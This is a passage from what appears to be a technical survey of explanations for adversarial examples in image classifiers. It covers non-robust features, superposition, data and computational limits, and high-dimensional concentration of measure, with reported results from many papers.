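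The bugs are easily disrupted. After a random flip, crop, rotation or change of colour, 85.7% of examples made by Nakkiran's method returned to their original label, while 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the false label. Crawford and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly, removes many bugs. At 3/255, it cut the share of low scores from 39.6% to 16.2%. The average change needed to alter a shared feature stayed at 0.013 per pixel, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

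An earlier study of sharpness-aware minimisation had found some robustness to small changes with no loss of clean accuracy, as one would expect if the method repairs bugs and leaves useful features alone. But the gain was slight. Robust accuracy rose from 3.7% to 7.5% at a perturbation size of 3/255.

The measure assumes that anything shared by several copies of a network comes from the data. But the copies also share an architecture and training, so a weakness of the architecture would count as a feature too. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that there is probably no sharp line between the two.

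### Whether the features are real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can help a network predict labels without giving it any information about what is in the picture. They test whether a feature also helps networks that learn without labels, using three methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of one image as the same; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

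Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, trained networks on them with each learning method, and then trained a linear classifier on what the networks had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves on real images. Under the least favourable method, the ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when they shared an architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

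This weakens the claim that the features are part of what makes a dog look like a dog, but it weakens the claim that accuracy depends on them much less. Benchmarks score labels, so a shortcut that predicts labels on new test images raises the score whether or not it counts as a feature, and a network that stops using it scores lower. A stronger objection would be that networks trained in other ways can reach the same accuracy without any patterns an attacker can reverse, but Li and colleagues found at most slight robustness with any of the methods.

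They also tested the claim that ordinary training on robust images gives a robust network. Using AutoAttack with an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, they measured 18.93% robust accuracy, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported with PGD. For networks that learned without labels, robust accuracy was as low as 0.23% with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255. They infer from these results that the data can't be the only source of the weakness.

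Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same gap. At 8/255, ordinary training on robust images gave 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on real images. They explain the gap differently from Li and colleagues. If the network trained on robust images were failing because of bugs, successful attacks on it would have low scores, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10. Most attacks altered shared features, so the network had somehow learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain none. When Crawford and colleagues used this network to build another dataset, the images looked like those built from an ordinary network.

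Their explanation is that robust features consist partly of non-robust ones. A robust network may combine many brittle patterns into a stable one, and an image that contains the stable pattern also contains the brittle ones, which ordinary training can learn. If this is right, the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues did not fully separate the two kinds of feature, and no choice of training images alone will make a network robust. The second experiment, in which networks learn from wrongly labelled images, doesn't depend on that separation. Crawford and colleagues also reproduced this experiment, with 62.0% accuracy for random labels and 33.4% for next-class labels.

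### Superposition

Two groups proposed in 2025 that the weakness lies in how a network stores its features. The idea comes from research on the inner workings of networks. A layer with $n$ units can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store many more features than that if it lets their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, then the network reads feature $j$ as

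$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The reading for one feature includes interference from other features that overlap with it. A natural image activates few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their contributions add up. If a thousand features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising each by 0.02 adds 1.0 to the target's reading.

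Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider superposition a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature occurs. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, they estimated the active features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into separate parts. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. The evidence for full-size networks is indirect, because nobody has a way to change the amount of superposition in one and test whether its robustness changes.

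Superposition would explain the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues too. An adversarial change would activate mixtures of features that are each useful, so another network could learn from it. Superposition would also imply a trade-off, which Gorton and Lewis call fundamental, because a network that represents its features separately can store fewer of them. The conflict in the task of Tsipras and colleagues comes from the data, so no network can avoid it. But under superposition, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it shares with other features.

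Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more modest claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't the only cause. In small linear networks, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between features, and PGD found nearly the same attack (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. They could also control how often attacks transferred between training runs. When the input features occurred independently, different runs arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features occurred together in a fixed pattern, the runs arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred.

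Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck at the last layer. When the bottleneck had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The wider networks were much more accurate, at 89.3% compared with 58.7%, and attacks still succeeded against them. Interference in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on the most accurate of these networks. Superposition in earlier layers, which they leave to later work, might explain more.

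## The view that the cost comes from limited data, computation and models

Tsipras and colleagues proved their theorem for a task in which no classifier is both accurate and robust. Many researchers doubt that classifying photographs is such a task, since people seem to do it both accurately and robustly. If such a classifier does exist, something must be preventing training from finding it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list three possible explanations: robust learning may need too much data, it may need too much computation even when the data are sufficient, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Nakkiran added in 2019 that the classifiers in use may be too simple.

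Limited data was an obvious possible cause of the loss in clean accuracy, because adversarially trained networks overfit badly. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 100% accuracy under PGD on its training images but 45.8% on test images. Its clean accuracy is 100% on the training images and 87.3% on the test images.

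### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can take far more examples than ordinary learning. Their task has two classes, each a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions:

$$y = \pm 1 \text{ with equal probability}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}.$$

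A typical feature has a mean of about 1 for one class and $-1$ for the other, with noise of size $\sigma$, which may grow as fast as $d^{1/4}$. Anyone who knew $\theta$ could classify robustly by weighting each feature by its mean. A learner has to estimate $\theta$, and the simplest way is to multiply each training example by its label and average the results, $\hat{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction is then the sign of $\hat{w}^\top x$.

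Suppose that $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 5$ and every mean is exactly 1 or $-1$. After one example the weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over so many features. The score on a new example of class $+1$ averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker, however, can shift any linear score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise makes that sum larger. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ the shift is about 10,200, enough to fool the classifier about half the time. If the learner averages ten examples, the weights are less noisy, the shift falls to about 3,800, and the attack almost never works.

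In general, one example is enough for a clean error of 1%, while this method needs on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples for a robust error of 1%. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half, so no other method does much better. For a fixed $\epsilon$, robust learning therefore needs roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples. The value of $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and about 518 for a photograph at Inception's resolution, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants.

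In the proof of the lower bound, a learner that has seen $n$ examples forms a best estimate $\bar{z}$ of the means. This estimate is shrunk toward zero, with entries of typical size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. Given what the learner knows, new examples of class $+1$ follow a distribution centred on $\bar{z}$, and those of class $-1$ follow one centred on $-\bar{z}$. If no entry of $\bar{z}$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in magnitude, the attacker can subtract $\bar{z}$ from examples of class $+1$ and add it to those of class $-1$. Both distributions are then centred on zero, and no classifier can tell them apart. The same change works against every learning algorithm, which may be another reason why attacks transfer.

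The number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. In a variant where every feature is either $-1$ or $1$, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, and a classifier that rounds first needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why MNIST, with its nearly black-and-white pixels, is so much easier than other datasets. A fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST examples their networks needed for robustness, but it made no difference on CIFAR-10.

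They also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, a large dataset of house-number photographs, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These results fit the theory, but they don't show how many images would be enough.

### Unlabelled images as a test

The natural test is to add more images, but labelling them is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the extra examples in Schmidt's task don't need correct labels. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples can guess the labels of the rest. If it guesses right two times out of three, the wrong guesses cancel half of the right ones. The average of the examples still points in the right direction, at a third of its full strength, and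 its noise shrinks as more examples are added.

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick out 500,000 more images from the collection that seemed to belong to the ten classes, excluding any close to a test image. They used an ordinary network to predict the labels, then trained a robust network on these images and the CIFAR-10 training set with TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version. The table gives their results at $\epsilon = 8/255$, along with earlier ones.

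| Training | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose with the extra images, as one would expect if a shortage of data causes part of the conflict between them. Part of the conflict remained, however. An ordinary network trained without the extra images had about 96.0% clean accuracy, and the robust network was about 11 points below that before the images were added and 6.7 points below it afterwards.

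SVHN allowed a cleaner test because it comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, and Carmon and colleagues could hide those labels. At $\epsilon = 4/255$, adding the extra images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% with guessed labels and to 86.4% with the true ones. Clean accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.1% with guessed labels and to 97.5% with the true ones. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the additional images rather than from knowing their true labels. On CIFAR-10, two popular augmentation schemes, which alter copies of existing images, added essentially nothing to robust training.

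The returns diminished quickly. The first 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain of all 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that difficulties in tuning the training make this trend hard to interpret. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points. It also found that additional images help only if they resemble CIFAR-10, and that the share belonging to the ten classes falls as more images are extracted from the collection. The slowdown may therefore reflect a lack of suitable images more than a limit on how much data can help. Later groups used generated images to overcome the shortage.

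### How adversarial training can lower clean accuracy

Schmidt's theorem is about robust accuracy, so it doesn't explain why adversarial training makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a small problem in which adversarial training has the same effect, even though the best possible predictor is both accurate and robust.

The input is a single number, nearly always a whole number and occasionally a whole number shifted by $\epsilon$. The correct output is the nearest whole number, so the graph of the correct outputs is a staircase. The training data contain some noise. An attacker may shift a whole number by $\epsilon$, which never changes the correct output. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and bad results can't be due to bad optimisation.

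With 40 examples, ordinary training fits something close to a straight line. The line is slightly wrong for the rare shifted inputs but good for all the whole numbers, including those missing from the training data. Adversarial training has to fit a flat step around every number in the training data, which produces an uneven staircase that fits badly at the missing numbers. With 25,000 examples, the training data include every whole number, and adversarial training gives lower error than ordinary training. If the correct output is the same for every input, the robust predictor is a flat line, and adversarial training helps at every sample size. Adversarial training therefore does harm when the robust predictor is more complicated than the fragile one and there are too few examples to determine it. Adding a thousand unlabelled examples with guessed labels removed most of the harm.

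Raghunathan and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as they added images. They concluded that insufficient samples cause the trade-off seen in practice. That is a large extrapolation, because the loss hadn't reached zero. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, had seen adversarially trained networks fall behind ordinary ones as the training set grew. The two groups also disagree about MNIST. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy there, and they attributed the difference between the two groups' results to how each group initialised its networks.

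### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that extra data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers. They used Gaussian classes like Schmidt's, with each feature averaging $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The classifier is linear with bounded weights, and the loss is $-y\,w^\top x$, which keeps falling as the score of the correct class grows.

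Under this loss, ordinary training gives every feature the largest allowed weight, with the sign of the feature's average after multiplying by the labels in the training data. Adversarial training does the same if that average is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, and gives the feature no weight if it is smaller. With very few examples, both classifiers are close to guessing, so the gap between them is small. As examples accumulate, the gap grows because ordinary training gets the signs right while adversarial training still leaves many features out. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\mu$, the gap eventually shrinks to zero, because with enough data every feature's average exceeds $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\mu$, the gap never closes, because more data only make adversarial training more likely to drop each feature.

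Chen and colleagues call the trade-off "provably unavoidable for existing adversarial training frameworks", which is too strong, since it disappears in their own weak-attacker case. They also measure the gap in loss rather than errors. Their loss is lower when the score is higher, even on examples that the classifier already gets right, so the gap can widen without any extra errors. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), a follow-up, distinguishes cases where more data help, cases where they hurt, and cases of "double descent", in which error falls, rises and falls again. Carmon and colleagues narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10 by adding images, as the theory predicts for a weak attacker once data are plentiful.

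### Computational barriers

A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation if a learner can search through enough classifiers. Suppose at least one of $N$ candidate classifiers is robust. A learner can test each candidate on the training examples, under the worst allowed changes, and keep the best. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the number of examples this takes grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so on the order of $d$ examples is enough for $2^d$ candidates. However, testing that many candidates takes time exponential in $d$.

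They then built a task that seems to have no shortcut. Both classes look like Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions except along a few hidden directions. Along each of these, one class's values cluster around certain points and the other's cluster in between. Someone who knows the directions can classify robustly, but finding them is hard. Each class's values match ordinary Gaussian noise in mean, variance and many higher moments, so almost any average that a learner computes is the same for both classes.

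The proof shows that any algorithm that learns through statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to learn a robust classifier for the task. A statistical query returns the average of some function over the data, with a small error. Gradient descent learns this way, because a gradient is an average over examples.

Finally, Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary learning easy by adding a feature that is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. A linear classifier can use this feature to label every clean example correctly, but an attacker who can change it by more than $\rho$ makes it useless, so the learner must again search for the hidden directions.

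In November 2018, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues) replaced the restriction to statistical queries with a standard assumption from cryptography. The robust classifier in its task tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves, but no efficient algorithm can learn it. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) presents tasks in which robust classification is possible but computationally inefficient.

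It is unknown whether any of this applies to photographs, and Bubeck and colleagues call a similar result for natural data the most important open question for their thesis. They designed their classes to hide the useful directions, and it's hard to see why cats and dogs would differ in such a way. Adversarial training also gets about half of CIFAR-10 right under attack, whereas efficient learners can barely beat chance on the constructed task. However, the 100% robust accuracy on training images is not evidence against a computational barrier, because fitting those images is the easy part and the barrier concerns finding a classifier that also works on new ones.

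### Classifiers that are too simple

The models in use may also be unable to represent a robust classifier. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example with many features, each equal to the label (1 or $-1$) with probability 0.51 and to its opposite otherwise. The attacker can change each feature by 0.5.

A linear classifier that uses one feature is right 51% of the time, attacked or not, since a change of 0.5 can't reverse the sign. One that adds up three features has 51.5% clean accuracy, but it withstands the attack only when all three are right, which happens 13.3% of the time. With 100,000 features, clean accuracy is almost 100% and robust accuracy is almost zero. Nakkiran proved that linear classifiers that simply add up some of the features always obey

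$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some constant $\gamma$, so a clean error near zero forces a robust error near one. A slightly more complicated classifier escapes the conflict altogether by rounding each feature to $-1$ or $1$ before adding.

Since rounding is such an easy fix, Nakkiran also gives a task that has none. The input is a string of bits $z$ and the label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function that takes exponential time to compute. An extra feature equals $\epsilon\, g(z)$, which reveals the label, but the attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier can therefore read the label from the extra feature, while a robust one has to compute $g$. In the tasks of Bubeck and colleagues, an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to find, whereas here any robust classifier is too slow to run. Nakkiran admits that such a function is unlikely to occur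 in nature and suggests considering instead a function that is too hard only for networks of a certain size.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited model capacity explains the CIFAR-10 results, because a network that reaches 100% robust accuracy on its training images seems flexible enough. Their objection has some merit, but the training accuracy only shows that the network can be robust around 50,000 particular images. A network might need to be much larger to be robust around every image of a cat.

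### How far apart the classes lie

All these explanations assume that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this assumption by measuring the distances between images with different labels. If an image of a cat and an image of a dog are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, an attacker can change both into the same image, and any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. The table gives the smallest $L_\infty$ distances they found.

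| Dataset | Twice the usual $\epsilon$ in their tests | Closest pair of training images with different labels | Closest test and training image with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than $2\epsilon$, and this would still hold for MNIST at the more common limit of 0.3. The figures exclude some bad training images: three in SVHN, and three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images in Restricted ImageNet.

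Yang and colleagues proved that separation of this kind is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Let $X^{(i)}$ be the set of all possible images of class $i$, and assign each picture to the class whose set is nearest:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x, X^{(i)}\big).$$

If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, an image changed by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so the label stays correct.

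This classifier needs the complete set of possible images, but a learner has only a sample. Replacing the full set with the sample produces a different classifier, which copies the label of the nearest training image. The measurements show that a test image of a dog is far from every training image of a cat, but not that it is any closer to a training image of a dog. The theorem would apply even to images with random labels, which nobody can learn to predict, as long as no two images were close together.

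The practical half of the paper attributes the trade-off to poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was 49.94 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. Dropout narrowed such gaps. Adding it to TRADES on SVHN raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. Dropout helped much less on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 86.43%, compared with 93.81% for an ordinary network.

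### How close adversarial training comes to the ideal boundary

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) make the opposite assumption, that the two classes overlap. The best clean accuracy then comes from the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class at every point. Its boundary runs where both classes are equally probable. They compare the Bayes classifier with the classifier that has the lowest robust error among all possible ways of dividing the space.

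They prove that, within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times $\epsilon$ if the ideal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if it has corners. A small shift in the boundary reduces clean accuracy only slightly, because near the ideal boundary both labels are almost equally likely to be right. This supports Nakkiran's view that a severe conflict can come from inflexible models. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is practically 1 for images whatever $\epsilon$ is.

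The new bound is still of little use for real images. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to $d$. For CIFAR-10, $d$ times the usual $\epsilon$ is already 96, while pixels only range from 0 to 1. The version for finite data needs at least about $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, which for CIFAR-10 is a number with nearly 7,000 digits. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training a network would find the best robust classifier.

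### Why the Tsipras theorem can also be true

None of these results contradicts the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because they concern different data. In the worked example of Schmidt's task, a typical feature has a mean of 1 and the attacker can shift it by 0.25. The feature stays useful, and the learner only needs enough examples to find its sign. In the Tsipras example, the weak features have a mean of 0.03 and the attacker can shift them by 0.06. This reverses the sign of their means, and no amount of data will help. Chen's theorem covers both cases, which meet where the attacker's shift equals the feature's mean ($\epsilon = \mu$).

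In Nakkiran's task, the features have a mean of 0.02 and the attack has size 0.5, but a robust classifier exists because each feature takes only two values and rounding restores it. Rounding can't restore the Gaussian features in the Tsipras task. Bubeck's hidden directions identify the class almost perfectly but are very hard to find. The one robust feature in the Tsipras task is easy to find but wrong 5% of the time. In the staircase problem, the attack never changes the correct answer. Morris and colleagues keep the data fixed and let $\epsilon$ shrink, and the Tsipras bound no longer applies once $\epsilon$ is below $2\eta$.

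Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They argue that classes overlap in the Tsipras task but not in real datasets. But a sample from the Tsipras task would also pass their test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, the closest pair with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, well above $2\epsilon$, which is 0.12. High-dimensional samples look well separated even when the underlying distributions overlap, so the measurement can't show whether real datasets resemble the Tsipras task. A better test is whether the loss of clean accuracy keeps shrinking as training sets grow, because the limit in the Tsipras theorem doesn't depend on the amount of data.

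## The view that high-dimensional geometry makes errors unavoidable

In 2018 several groups of theorists proposed that adversarial examples need no special cause, because every real classifier misclassifies some ordinary images. If images have thousands of dimensions and are spread out widely enough, almost every image lies close to a misclassified one, wherever the mistakes occur. More data or better training would then help only by making ordinary mistakes rarer.

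Tsipras and colleagues defend a different view. Under their theorem, a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust, whereas under the geometric argument it must first become extremely accurate. The geometric view is still pessimistic, because the required accuracy can be far beyond what anyone has reached.

### Concentration of measure

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If a point has that many coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, their squares add up to about 3,072, so the point lies about 55 from the centre. This distance has a standard deviation of only 0.7, so nearly all such points lie in a thin shell. Yet along any one direction fixed in advance, a point is typically only about 1 from the centre.

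Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of these points. One way to keep the errors away from the other points is to put them all on one side, for instance at every point whose first coordinate is above 2.33. Half of all points have a positive first coordinate, so raising it by at most 2.33 moves them into the error set. A change of 4.65 is enough for 99% of all points, because their first coordinate is above −2.33. These distances are small compared with 55.

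A different arrangement of the errors would not help. If the classifier erred on the 1% of points farthest from the centre, those beyond 57.1, half of all points would be within 1.65 of an error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that the flat-sided set is the best possible. Its name comes from an old problem in geometry, to find the shape with the shortest boundary for a given area, which is the circle. A shape with a short boundary also grows slowly when one adds a thin strip all the way round it. For Gaussian points, the set that grows most slowly is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let $A_\eta$ be the set of all points within a distance $\eta$ of a set $A$, and let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function. Then

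$$P(A) = \Phi(a) \quad\text{implies}\quad P(A_\eta) \ge \Phi(a + \eta).$$

For a set of probability 1%, $a$ is −2.33, which gives the two distances above. Concentration of measure means that a small expansion of any sizeable set covers almost the whole space.

Lowering the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. With one error in a million, half of all points are within 4.75 of an error, and with one in a billion, half are within 6.00. To keep 90% of points more than 2 away from any error, a classifier needs a clean error rate of at most 0.05%.

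### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on points that each lie on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on, which can be done perfectly by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that moves a point along its own sphere, so that the correct label can't change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Even the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were on the spheres, where the data lie, which contradicts some researchers' earlier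 view that adversarial examples lie only where no real data occur. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors nearby. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, given after a rotation of the input by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

and it makes no errors if and only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 = 0.59$ and 1. A random point on the inner sphere has small values of $z_i^2$ in all 500 directions, so the sum comes out close to the average of the $\alpha_i$. If that average is right, the network labels nearly every random point correctly, even when most of the individual values are wrong. An attacker only has to move the point towards the directions where $\alpha_i$ is too large. This happened when Gilmer and colleagues trained the network on a million points. It again made no errors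 on 20 million new points, although most of its 500 values were outside the range. When they started training from a perfect set of values, the average loss went on falling, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps.

The isoperimetric argument works on a sphere too. A single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so distances shrink by that factor. If a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

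$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

or 0.10 when $\mu$ is 1% and $n$ is 500. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights, and measured both quantities during training. The distances were all close to this limit. On this dataset, then, the networks had placed their errors about as well as possible, and could become more robust only by making fewer of them.

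Errors are avoidable on this task, since the ellipsoid network reached a perfect solution with unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that is nearly perfect, even under attack, after training on a modest number of points. The method uses the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart. Points on the inner sphere are therefore about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, and a small change to a point hardly affects its distances to the others.

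### Theorems for wider classes of data

Photographs don't lie on two spheres, so other groups looked for weaker assumptions. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that pictures come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of $d$ Gaussian random numbers into a picture. Smooth here means, in the simplest case, that changing the list by a distance $t$ changes the picture by at most $Lt$. Any classifier of pictures then also divides up the space of lists, where the Gaussian inequality applies. If no class has more than half of the probability, the share of pictures that a change of at most $\eta$ can move into another class is at least

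$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

With $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. A typical picture, suitably scaled, has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the change is small relative to the picture when $d$ is large and $L$ is not. The limit gets tighter with more classes. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two accurate classifiers share most of these changes, which may be another reason attacks transfer.

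Their theorem counts every change of label as a success for the attacker, even if the altered picture really belongs to the new class. It therefore applies even to people and to a classifier that makes no mistakes. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes don't fool people, natural pictures can't come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, do without a generator. They treat a picture as a point in a cube, with every number between 0 and 1, and assume only that the probability density of each class never exceeds some value $U$. A uniform distribution has $U = 1$, and $U$ grows as the pictures of a class crowd together. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random picture from this class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within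 an $L_2$ distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If $U$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 1, this exceeds 99.9%, although opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart for CIFAR-10. The same formula holds for $L_\infty$ changes, but it is nearly useless there because an $L_\infty$ attack is interesting only if $\epsilon$ is far below 1. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets in the cube really do expand that slowly, so this isn't a weakness of their proof.

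Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove the most general version in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They show that in any concentrated space, a classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, has an error close to almost every point. Concentration means that any set with at least half of the probability lies close to almost everything. The 1% error set must therefore lie close to at least half of the space. Otherwise, the points far from it would make up more than half, so they would have to lie close to some of the errors, which is a contradiction. Expanding the error set to include that nearby half, and then expanding it again, covers almost everything. The result includes the sphere and the Gaussian as special cases, as well as any data with $n$ independent components, where changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them is enough to reach an error. This generality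 makes the constants worse.

The spheres theorem and the theorem for concentrated spaces both assume that the classifier makes some errors on unperturbed pictures. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, extends a line of work that bounds robust error without this assumption. To get the bound, each picture of one class is paired with a picture of the other, so that as many pairs as possible are less than $2\epsilon$ apart. Under attack, any classifier gets at least one picture in each of these close pairs wrong, so its robust error is at least half the share of close pairs. The bound is hard to use for real datasets because Yang and colleagues found no two pictures with different labels that were this close at the usual values of $\epsilon$.

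### Errors on noisy pictures

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a way to use the Gaussian inequality without assuming anything about how photographs are distributed. They start from one photograph and add Gaussian noise to it. The noisy copies have a Gaussian distribution because the researchers made them that way. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within

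$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

of an error. As Dohmatob summarises the argument, adversarial examples are a natural consequence of the errors that a classifier makes on noisy images.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet picture wrong. With 268,203 numbers per picture, the noise has length about 52, but half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues needed so much more noise than adversarial change to do comparable damage. To increase this distance from 0.23 to 0.5, the classifier could misclassify at most about three noisy copies in ten million.

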